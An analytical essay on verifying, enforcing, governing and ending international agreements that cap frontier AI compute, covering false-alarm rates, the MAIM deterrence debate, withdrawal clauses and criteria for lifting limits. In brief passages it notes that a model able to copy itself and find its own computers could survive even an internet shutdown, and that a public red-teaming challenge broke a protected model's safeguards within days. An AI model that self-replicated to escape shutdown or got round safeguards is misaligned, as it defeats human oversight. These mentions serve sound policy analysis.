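Months of warning help a government only if it can decide how to respond. When inspectors report something odd, the government has to judge how likely the other state is to be cheating, and that likelihood can be surprisingly low even when a good test has indicated a breach.

If 5% of 1,000 suspected sites are in violation, 50 are guilty and 950 are innocent. A test that catches 90% of violations but also flags 10% of innocent sites would flag 45 of the 50 and 95 of the 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged sites, or about 32%, would be in violation, so a government that treated every flag as proof would accuse about two innocent operators for each guilty one.

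Testing the flagged sites again improves the odds a great deal, provided the new test makes its mistakes independently of the old one:

| Flags in a row | Violations still flagged | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 1 | 97% |

Each extra test also misses some violations. Requiring three flags misses 27% of them, compared with 10% for a single flag. Tests often share a weakness, too. If half of the 95 false alarms come from something permanent, such as a cooling plant that looks wrong for its building, a second look at satellite images will flag those sites again, and only 44% of the sites flagged twice will be in violation. The second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as chip records or interviews.

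How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the chance that the violation is real, M the harm from ignoring a real one, and F the harm from acting against an innocent state. Acting makes sense if

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

M has to be more than twice F at 32%, but only more than about a quarter of F at 81%. A request for an explanation does an innocent state almost no harm, so one flag is enough to justify one. Bombing an innocent data centre in a nuclear-armed country might do as much harm as the breach. F would then equal M, and the government would have to be more than 50% sure, or surer still once it allowed for the chance that the bombing fails.

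### Acting on ambiguous findings

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out five responses to inconclusive evidence, from mildest to most severe. Inspectors can start by asking for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972. When the Soviet Union complained in the commission about shelters that hid American missile silos from its satellites, the United States made the shelters smaller.

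If the explanation doesn't satisfy inspectors, they can investigate the suspicious site more closely than they could investigate every site, for example by sampling more of its chips. The accused state bears some of the cost, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order. The next checks are more intrusive. Tests can reveal more than a yes or no, and people can read declarations that only software had examined before. The host's own employees would read them first, and foreign inspectors might eventually read the code itself.

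The fourth response is a precautionary pause, in which the accused state turns off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. The paper warns of a high economic cost, but a short pause at one site looks affordable. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price the paper uses elsewhere, idling 100,000 H100s for a week costs about $34 million, though customers who depend on the service could lose much more. A pause immediately stops any violation on those chips and is easy to reverse, but it has no effect on a hidden site.

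The last option is a partial penalty, which would deter a state from splitting one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. If each small step is worth 1 to the cheating state and draws a penalty of 2, the state would lose more than it gains. But an innocent state that a test wrongly flags in 10% of inspection rounds would lose an average of 0.2 per round, so it would want compensation or a way to appeal.

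The paper also suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors can. That seems reasonable for a data centre full of commercial chips. At a military site, it could repeat the mistake the United States made when it treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt.

### From consultation to force

If suspicion hardens, the other parties can go further. The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody has tried most of these responses against an AI project:

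| Response | How soon it affects the suspected work | Is the threat believable? | What it may set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Days if the state is honest, years if it lies | Yes, it costs almost nothing | A cheat learns that it should hide the evidence |
| Inspection | Days to months | Yes, if the state has already agreed to it | A quarrel over spying |
| Suspended chip supply | Months, since installed chips keep running | Fairly, though suppliers lose sales | Retaliation in trade |
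| Sanctions | Months to years | Doubtful against a very large economy | A wider economic conflict |
| Resumed development | However long a restart takes | Only if the state would accept a race | The end of the agreement |
| Sabotage | Uncertain | Fairly, since states have done it before | Sabotage in return, or worse |
| Force | Hours after the order | Doubtful against a nuclear power | War |

Consultation can take years when a state is lying. In 1983 the United States detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the breach only in 1989. Inspections can be slow too. The false alarm at Kumchang-ri took about nine months to clear up after the suspicion became public.

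*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the supply chains for the best hardware are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years, which makes suspending chip supply a serious threat. But the accused state keeps the chips it has. If its computing capacity would otherwise have doubled every six months, a three-month embargo leaves it with 71% of what it would have had. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would have performed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP during those three months. The accused state may also have supplies of its own to withhold. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, during its tariff dispute with the United States in 2025.

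Sanctions are slower still. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after an opposition group revealed the Natanz plant. The 2015 nuclear deal added a faster mechanism: a complaint would restore the old sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. An AI agreement could copy this mechanism, but an automatic penalty would punish an innocent state if the complaint rested on a single mistaken flag.

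Gan's model of a pause relies on the threat of resumed development, and false alarms make that threat dangerous to use. If there is a 1% chance each month that a false alarm makes someone restart, a 36-month pause has a 70% chance of lasting to the end. If second checks reduce the monthly chance to 0.1%, the figure rises to 96%.

So the responses in the middle of the list are slow, given that 10,000 chips could break a cap of 10^25 FLOP in a month, and the fast responses at the end are the most likely to start a war. The precautionary pause is the main exception. An adviser should want the parties to agree in advance when a pause begins, how long it lasts and what ends it.

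### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think that sabotage and force would restrain states even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state doesn't make a bid for dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

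The argument requires that states can see what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and Khoja say they can, because frontier data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, and security at most laboratories is lax. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that concealed sites or distributed training could hide a project, and that even a government that knows about a project might misjudge what its model can do.

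A related problem is what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, with a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, objects that progress towards this is gradual. A state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack, and might then finish too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, no rival has taken down the American power grid, although nobody has specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear reply. But an outsider would find it much harder to identify the day a company's research became fully autonomous than to tell that a power grid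 had failed.

MIRI also says the plan is circular. The threat of an attack is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add verification later. That avoids the problem if espionage is good enough at the start, which is the point in dispute.

States must also be able to disable the projects they detect. MIRI thinks sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it, since developers can restore a saved version of their model and rebuild damaged equipment. Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued at a slower pace.

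The threat of delay may not deter a state that has a lot to gain from winning. Suppose a state values winning at 100 and the project costs it 5. It will carry on unless sabotage cuts its chance of success below 5%. If wider attacks would do it another 20 in damage whether it won or not, that threshold rises to 25%. This is why MIRI expects a state that relied on MAIM to end up threatening targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to lead to war.

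Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, similarly object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well keep trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because early, limited attacks show that worse will follow, and the racing state has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival, but slowing a rival falls well short of preventing superintelligence.

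The remaining premise is that states would attack before a rival's lead became decisive. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this because governments see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. China might also fear retaliation, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the uncertain, more distant risk of American dominance to an immediate risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as the danger becomes clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

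Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. But MAIM does not need all seven. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, so the victim has to know who attacked and still be able to strike back. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, MAIM threatens to stop a project in advance, so it does not depend on identifying an attacker or being able to retaliate. This does not answer the objections about red lines and visibility.

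Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right that a government could panic and attack without any theory of deterrence, but one that has publicly promised to attack at a red line will find it harder to wait for a second check of the intelligence.

### What would make the threat stable

Barnett and Scher think the stability of such a standoff depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a breakout takes. Detection and response together have to take less time than the breakout. States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, and improve visibility with something like the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly over one another's territory. They could also avoid large jumps from one response to the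 next and agree on ways to de-escalate. With enough of these changes, Barnett and Scher observe, the standoff starts to resemble an agreement with verification. The standoff would still not stop a state that had purely economic reasons for building a superintelligence it couldn't control.

Barnett and Scher say that projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and other private thieves, but weak enough for rival governments to get in. A state may also run out of ways to sabotage a rival that repairs each weakness. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, says that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which it calls dangerously unstable. Better security at AI companies, which almost everyone recommends for other reasons, would remove the milder options first.

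Two papers by RAND researchers draw the opposite lesson. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. (Mueller and Mazarr worked with Rehman on his critique.) If an attack would achieve little, neither side gains much by striking first in a crisis. But resilience protects a state that cheats on an agreement as well as it protects the others.

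MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can observe both, and an attack on either would be more likely to succeed. A treaty that caps compute and registers chips would set such a line, and inspections would show who had crossed it. Force would then be a last resort. Its record is mixed even against weak states without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq began secret enrichment work the next year. Syria didn't rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

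### Whether governments could still stop AI at home

A company may be breaking the agreement without its government's knowledge, in which case the quickest remedy is for that government to shut the work down. It has to be able to. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to undo:

| Reversal | Number | Examples |
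|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods, the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips nobody can trace, training spread over small sites, an economy that depends on AI |
| Possible | 4 | Monitoring devices that cheats have defeated, lobbying by AI companies, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett's plan therefore relies on stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. If one already exists, the government has to watch every small cluster that could run it, and if the model can copy itself and find its own computers, even shutting down the global internet might not be enough.

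For large training runs, a government that acted today could probably still succeed. Barnett acknowledges that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing capacity. His evidence that the opportunity is shrinking includes smuggling, growing numbers of chips in smaller countries, published research on distributed training, and the race to automate AI research. Epoch AI's growing success in locating chips is evidence against this, though the number of chips that nobody can find may still be rising.

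Barnett says there is no clear point of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning alone would have supported acting early in any year. It is more persuasive here because several measures he proposes are cheap, such as building location reporting into new chips and requiring companies to report their stocks. His suggestion that small buyers rent computing capacity from large cloud companies is harder to accept, because although it would keep the chips in a few places, it would also give more power to some of the companies whose political influence he lists as a danger.

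He also argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This is plausible for chip embargoes and sanctions. But being afraid of AI does not make anyone less afraid of nuclear war, so a leader might give up profitable research and still refuse to bomb Shanghai or Virginia.

A government could test its powers at home with a drill. It would order the owners of registered clusters to stop work for an hour, at a time not announced in advance, and record how long each took to comply. If a million chips rent for $2 an hour each, the drill would cost about $2 million in lost rental. Hospitals and other essential users would need exemptions, and listing them would show how much the country already depends on the chips.

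### What war games, past cases and models could settle

The exercises MIRI describes suggest that sabotage slows projects without stopping them, but MIRI calls the sample limited. Researchers could run a larger series to find out how officials treat uncertain evidence. Half of the teams would receive one flag, meaning a 32% chance that the breach is real, and the other half would receive two, meaning an 81% chance. If half of the two-flag teams and only a fifth of the one-flag teams chose sabotage or force, about 40 games in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the two groups behaved alike, second checks would be doing little to prevent rash decisions. The games should include former officials from both China and the United States, and some teams should be able to turn to a consultative commission. War games are a poor guide to whether a real leader would risk a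 nuclear exchange, because the players are in no danger.

Historical cases are better evidence on that, and on speed. A useful dataset would list every suspected breach of an arms agreement and record when the suspicion arose, whether it was correct, what the accuser did, and how long that took. For cases of sabotage, it would also record how soon the target resumed work. Barnett and Scher warn that much of this history is probably classified, so governments may have to commission the study themselves.

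Researchers could use models to work out which combinations of checks and responses are stable. The most useful addition to a model like Gan's would be false alarms, with a choice of responses instead of a single restart. The model could then show how long the parties can spend on a second check and still have time to respond.

MIRI asks why states have not already threatened or sabotaged one another's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. Historians and intelligence analysts could start on this question now. States may not yet believe that AI will be decisive, in which case new evidence could change their behaviour quickly. They may fear retaliation, which would make them unlikely to carry out the threat on which MAIM depends. Or sabotage may already have begun, and the victims may have mistaken it for ordinary faults.

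## Who runs an agreement, how its limits change and how it ends

Someone needs the authority to order an inspection, lower a cap when training methods improve, and let a medical laboratory exceed it. Governments could share that authority in three ways. Two states could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. A few states could set up a technical body and keep control of it, or almost every state could join an agency like the IAEA.

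| | Two states | Small coalition | Universal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Each state's own officials | The technical body and the leading states | The agency's staff |
| Who can block a lower cap | Either state | Any member of the ruling council | No single state, if a board votes by majority |
| Main weakness | Other countries can catch up | A quarrel between the leaders stops everything | Slow to build, and weak against great powers |

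The two-state arrangement would be the quickest to start because it could work without an agency, as the INF and START treaties did. But Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China halted, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A universal agency would cover that country. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty for such an agency, borrowing principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists objections to an "IAEA for AI", including AI's speed, the role of private companies, and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one governments formed after Hiroshima. The IAEA opened more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,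 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests building an AI counterpart in five phases, starting with joint model tests and ending with trial audits of data centres.

The IAEA's board has 35 members and usually decides by majority, so an accused state can't block a finding against it. In 2006 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 27 votes to three. But only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a veto can shield themselves or their allies. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both have a veto, so a universal agency would give smaller states more say but little power over either country.

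Scher and colleagues' coalition lies between these arrangements. They sketch a path to it that starts with joint American and Chinese declarations, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and brings in other states along the way. They call the path hypothetical, but it fits the present situation, since the two governments have already announced a channel for incidents.

### Two members with a veto each

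In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, and appoints a Director-General for four years, renewable once. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors their use and oversees limits on research. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

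Developers would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site before any training run above the monitoring threshold. Either inspector could refuse or demand changes, and the draft doesn't require them to give a reason. A Brazilian university would need permission from both the United States and China to train a medium-sized model, while Brazil would have no say over American or Chinese runs.

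The consensus rule works worst when the United States or China is the suspect. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host must then grant access within 24 hours, and may have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council has to approve each one by consensus, so if China suspects a site in Nevada, the United States can block the inspection with its own vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it takes a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection.

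The consensus rule also seems to let a member accused of breaking the agreement block a finding against it. A member may use force before the council reviews whether doing so was justified, and could then block an unfavourable verdict.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the technical body pass everything it learns to both governments, which also run their own intelligence efforts. This helps each government form a suspicion but doesn't give it access to the suspected site. A better rule would stop the accused government from voting on an inspection. In an agreement with two members, the accuser would then decide alone, which is acceptable for an inspection but not for sanctions or force.

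### Who can block a change

If someone finds a way to train models with a third of the compute, and waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can lower the cap immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This is fast enough because even if methods improve tenfold a year, they improve by only about 21% in a month.

From day 31, either government can end the lower cap by withholding its approval. One might do so because its own companies use the new method, or because it wants a concession on chip exports in return for its approval. If the deadlock lasts two years and methods improve threefold a year, the old cap will allow a model that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. If methods improve tenfold a year, it will allow one that would have taken 100 times as much.

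Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That is a good reason to make the limits hard to loosen, but it doesn't apply to tightening them. An emergency cut could instead stay in force until both governments agreed to lift it. To keep the Director-General from becoming too powerful, the parties could allow only one such cut a year and limit its size.

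They could also write a falling cap into the agreement. If the cap fell threefold each year while methods improved tenfold, it would be about 11 times too loose after two years, compared with 100 times for a fixed cap. The draft already lets the technical body test models trained under the cap, so the body could measure how fast methods actually improve and propose corrections.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a precedent for tightening limits quickly. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, with no new ratification. The United States and China are unlikely to let others outvote them on AI, so limits that tighten automatically on a schedule they accept in advance look more realistic.

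Members outside the council may find the draft agreement too easy to change. The council can amend it alone, while the other members can only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. A state's obligations could therefore change without its consent.

### Treaties with an exit but no finish

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asked how such an agreement should end. He found no treaty in his survey that specifies conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and it ceases to apply. Most of the clauses he found concern a state that wants to leave early:

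| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
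| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and Montreal Protocol | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 1 year, but not during a war | Nobody |

(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty's text says three.)

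These treaties did not need an end condition because nobody expected nerve agents or plague to become safe. The kind of AI agreement Scher and colleagues want is meant to delay advanced AI until it can be built safely, so its members need a way to tell when that is.

Finke assumes a cap on training compute that members raise in steps, and judges each possible condition for raising it by four tests. He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy means the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it. Sovereignty means a government that changes its mind still has a way out. Verifiability means everyone can agree whether the condition has been met. Precedent means similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

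| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, such as expert agreement that risks have fallen | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
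| Let a new body set the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed term is easy to verify, but its end date doesn't indicate how much danger remains. Expert agreement comes closest to measuring that. The members could ask a council of experts to forecast the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, or to declare when a list of technical problems has been solved. Finke rates the verifiability of expert agreement as "medium", which seems too high, since Washington and Beijing would each pick experts they trusted and might get opposite answers.

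Nobody can yet write a good condition for lifting the limits, so Finke recommends leaving the task to a new organisation. It would have five years to propose conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke models this on the ozone treaties but reverses their order. The Vienna Convention committed its members mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke's agreement would start with the limits and set the terms for lifting them later.

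### Four months' notice, or twelve

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. The members want to be free to move ahead before it draws level. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, according to Epoch AI figures that Finke cites. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free on the day the site was ready. In general,

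longest safe notice = construction time − time taken to notice the construction.

If the members took six weeks to detect a breach, the notice period could be no longer than about two and a half months. But if the outsider needed a gigawatt site, which takes 12 months to build on the fastest current plans, the notice period could be almost a year. Finke assumes a cap high enough that breaking it requires a large data centre. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could break it in days with 10,000 chips in an existing building, and no practical notice period would be short enough. The members would instead have to prevent the outsider from getting the chips.

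Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. Finke puts it at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. Where a treaty has no exit clause but international law still allows withdrawal, the default notice period is 12 months (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016, *Exit Clauses*).

Scher and colleagues also choose 12 months' notice, because they worry about what the departing state could do. The United States or China would already have the data centres it needed, so the notice period is most of the warning the other states would get. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) adds that long notice may encourage states to join by protecting them from a partner's sudden exit.

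Under the draft, a departing state must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and the other members may still attack it if it later works towards superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave because an outsider was catching up would lose the hardware it needed to compete. For a great power, this is close to having no right to leave, so it may refuse to sign.

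### What North Korea did with its notice

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that only one day of the original notice remained. The United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty, and many other members don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

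A four-month notice period would have made no difference if North Korea could use up most of it in advance. An AI agreement should say that if a state suspends its notice of withdrawal and later revives it, the notice period starts again from zero. It should also require that inspectors stay until the period ends. The other members could then treat expelling inspectors during that period as a breach, even if the state had given notice. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) explains that under international law, a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect.

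But a better clause would not have stopped the bomb, and sanctions didn't either. The other states had almost four years to respond between the withdrawal and the first test, whereas a state with a large AI cluster could exceed a strict cap within days of the inspectors leaving.

A state's reasons for leaving would also be hard to dispute. North Korea cited American hostility and an IAEA resolution. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states. In each case the government decided for itself that the events were extraordinary.

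Schmidt, a political scientist who studied treaties registered with the United Nations, found that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may be enough to sustain a trade agreement, but a government that expects AI to give it lasting dominance has less reason to care about future treaties.

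### Ending too soon, or never

Finke's recommendation and Scher and colleagues' draft have opposite defaults. Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years unless the members accept new conditions or an extension. If that takes unanimity, a state that wants to race can make the agreement lapse by refusing. Under the draft, the limits continue until the council agrees to lift them, so a state that benefits from them can block their removal.

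Finke warns that an end date could also lead developers who don't expect a renewal to spend an agreement's last years preparing to expand. A stockpile of chips would make the restart faster, as it would under Plan A.

A permanent limit also has drawbacks. If advanced AI would add two percentage points a year to economic growth, a ten-year halt would leave the world economy about 18% smaller than it would be without the halt. Existing models would remain in use, but the poorest countries might lose the most from the delay. The draft gives those countries no vote.

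The larger fear is that two governments would get used to having the power to approve other countries' research, see all the inspection data and deny chips to non-members. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose to limit abuse through multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency. Their comparison is persuasive if someone would otherwise build a controllable superintelligence soon, but it doesn't justify leaving the same two states in charge for decades.

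Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes instead that a coalition modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, should have a monopoly on building AGI, partly to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Scher and colleagues also list a monitored global project among the possible conditions for lifting their limits. But Finke points out that such a project could become powerful compared with any single state. If the limits could end only once a particular country took part in the project, that country could keep them in place by staying out.

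One compromise would give the limits and the two leaders' powers different defaults. The cap would continue until the members agreed to raise it. The leaders' exclusive right to approve foreign training runs would pass after five years to inspectors chosen by all the members, unless most members voted to renew it. Neither leader could then keep its privileges just by blocking a higher cap.

### Evidence that it is safe to resume

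An October 2025 public statement, which Roussel and colleagues quote, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues would also require strong controls on misuse and a record of several years in which researchers had solved alignment problems. These aims are reasonable, but none has a measurement that would settle a disagreement between two governments over whether it had been met.

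The length of the wait depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe. In his main scenario, the final model's risk without protection would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If a developer put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months. It would take almost three years if the research were half as productive, and more than 14 years if it were a tenth as productive. Finke's five years would be enough only if productivity were at least 29% of Gan's figure, which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

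Good results in tests of existing safeguards can mislead. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A period without incidents is also weak evidence, because the cap would have kept the most dangerous models from existing. Someone who wanted to prolong the agreement could also cause an incident on purpose.

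A mathematical proof that a system can't cause a given harm would be much stronger, though Finke notes that many developers treat this as infeasible. A full account of the concepts behind a model's answers would also help, but researchers have no agreed test for whether it is complete.

All these methods share a difficulty. While the cap holds, researchers can study only the models it allows, but they need to know whether their methods will work on stronger ones. The members could find out by raising the cap about threefold at a time. Before each step, safety researchers would publish predictions of what the larger model would do, including which safeguards would fail. Independent American and Chinese teams would then test the model at a monitored site.

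Four steps would raise the cap about a hundredfold. Even if the safeguards held at all four, the chance of failure at each step could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. The members would therefore need many separate predictions per step, and both a record of success and an explanation of why the methods work.

The members would also need a way to withdraw a model already in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta's policy on halting development a score of 50%, partly because it doesn't cover such withdrawals. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so the members should forbid publishing them until the next step has confirmed that the model is safe.

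The adviser could ask researchers to run a trial now, using only models below any proposed cap. They would make predictions from small models and test them on models three, ten and 30 times larger. If the predictions held, she could support an agreement that raises its cap in steps. If they failed even at this scale, she should not set an end date for a halt, and should press harder for limits on the powers of whoever runs the halt.
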